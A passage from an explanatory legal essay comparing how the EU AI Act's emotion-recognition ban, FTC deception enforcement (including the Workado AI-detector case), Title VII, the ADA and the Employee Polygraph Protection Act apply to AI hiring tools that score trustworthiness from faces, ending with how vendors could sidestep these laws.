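The ban covers the trustworthiness tool if the software first labels an applicant uneasy and then marks her down for it. But a developer could train a model to predict labellers' ratings of trustworthiness from facial movements without first identifying an emotion. The vendor could then argue that the software infers character, not emotion. That argument is stronger for software that infers the Big Five traits from a still photograph. The ban does not cover software that infers emotions from the wording of a written answer, because it applies only to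 biometric data such as faces, voices and movements.

Such products would still count as high-risk if employers used them for recruitment. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them and declare their accuracy. These requirements could expose a bad tool, but not if the provider measures accuracy against labellers' impressions.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, including a delay to many duties for high-risk systems. It did not propose to change the ban on inferring emotions.

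A ban settles the scientific question in advance, so individual workers don't have to argue it. But it also treats a vendor with good evidence the same as one with none. If someone developed software that really could recognise distress in employees, a company still could not use it at work outside the medical and safety exception. The Act requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year, but changing the list would take new legislation. Given the present evidence on faces and emotions, this seems a minor drawback, and the concerns about power and intrusion would remain even if the software improved.

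### False claims about a product

Consumer-protection law concerns the vendor's claim itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The agency also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC can therefore win by showing that the vendor lacked adequate evidence that its product works, without proving that the product doesn't work.

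In 2025 the FTC used this approach against Workado, which sold software for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised the detector as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had built it to classify academic writing, and independent tests on general-purpose writing found it 53 percent accurate, which is hardly better than random guessing if half the texts come from AI. Workado settled, and the final order bars it from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

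The dispute was about whether the company could know what it said it could, so nobody had to show that the detector treated women differently from men, or one ethnic group differently from another. A claim that software measures trustworthiness from a face could be challenged on the same grounds, and EPIC's earlier complaint about HireVue made this kind of challenge.

However, the law protects the customer, who in this case is the employer. An applicant who loses a job because of a false score cannot sue under the federal law, because only the FTC can enforce it. An order like Workado's makes a vendor stop making its claims or support them, but it does not reopen decisions that customers have already made. A vendor can also avoid such an order by making vaguer claims. For example, it can replace "measures trustworthiness with 90 percent accuracy," which someone can check, with "helps you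 find people you'll love working with," which is closer to ordinary sales talk.

### Who has to prove what

The laws differ most in what the person or agency bringing a case must establish before the other side has to explain itself.

| Route | Who can bring a case | What they must show | What the other side must then show | Can it reach a tool with equal group outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII, as courts have applied it | Applicants, the federal government | A particular practice causes a group disparity | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | No |
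| Title VII, as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it | The same | A disparity, and an alternative that works just as well with less of one | A plausible business reason, with a presumption in its favour | No |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Applicants, the federal government | The test screens someone out because of a disability | The test is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Yes |
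| Employee Polygraph Protection Act | Workers, applicants, the Labor Department | The employer requested or used a lie detector | An exemption applies | Yes |
| EU ban on inferring emotions | National authorities | The system infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education | The use is for medical or safety reasons | Yes |
| FTC action for deception | The FTC | The vendor made an important claim that was false or had no reasonable basis | Nothing formally, but it will need evidence for the claim | Yes |

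Only the FTC's route centers on whether a knowledge claim is true, regardless of group outcomes or who the applicant is. Under the two bans, legislators have already judged the science, and the dispute is about whether a product fits the definition. Under Title VII, evidence about validity can decide a case, but the applicant must first show a disparity between groups.

A vendor could avoid most of these laws with a few changes to the trustworthiness tool. It could rename the result a "fit score", train the model directly on managers' ratings so that it never labels an emotion or judges honesty, adjust it until women and men pass at similar rates, and promise customers nothing specific. The tool would pick people no better than before. In the United States, a rejected applicant without a disability would have little ground for a federal claim, because women and men would pass at similar rates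 and the vendor would no longer claim that the tool judges honesty. The FTC would have no definite statement by the vendor to challenge.
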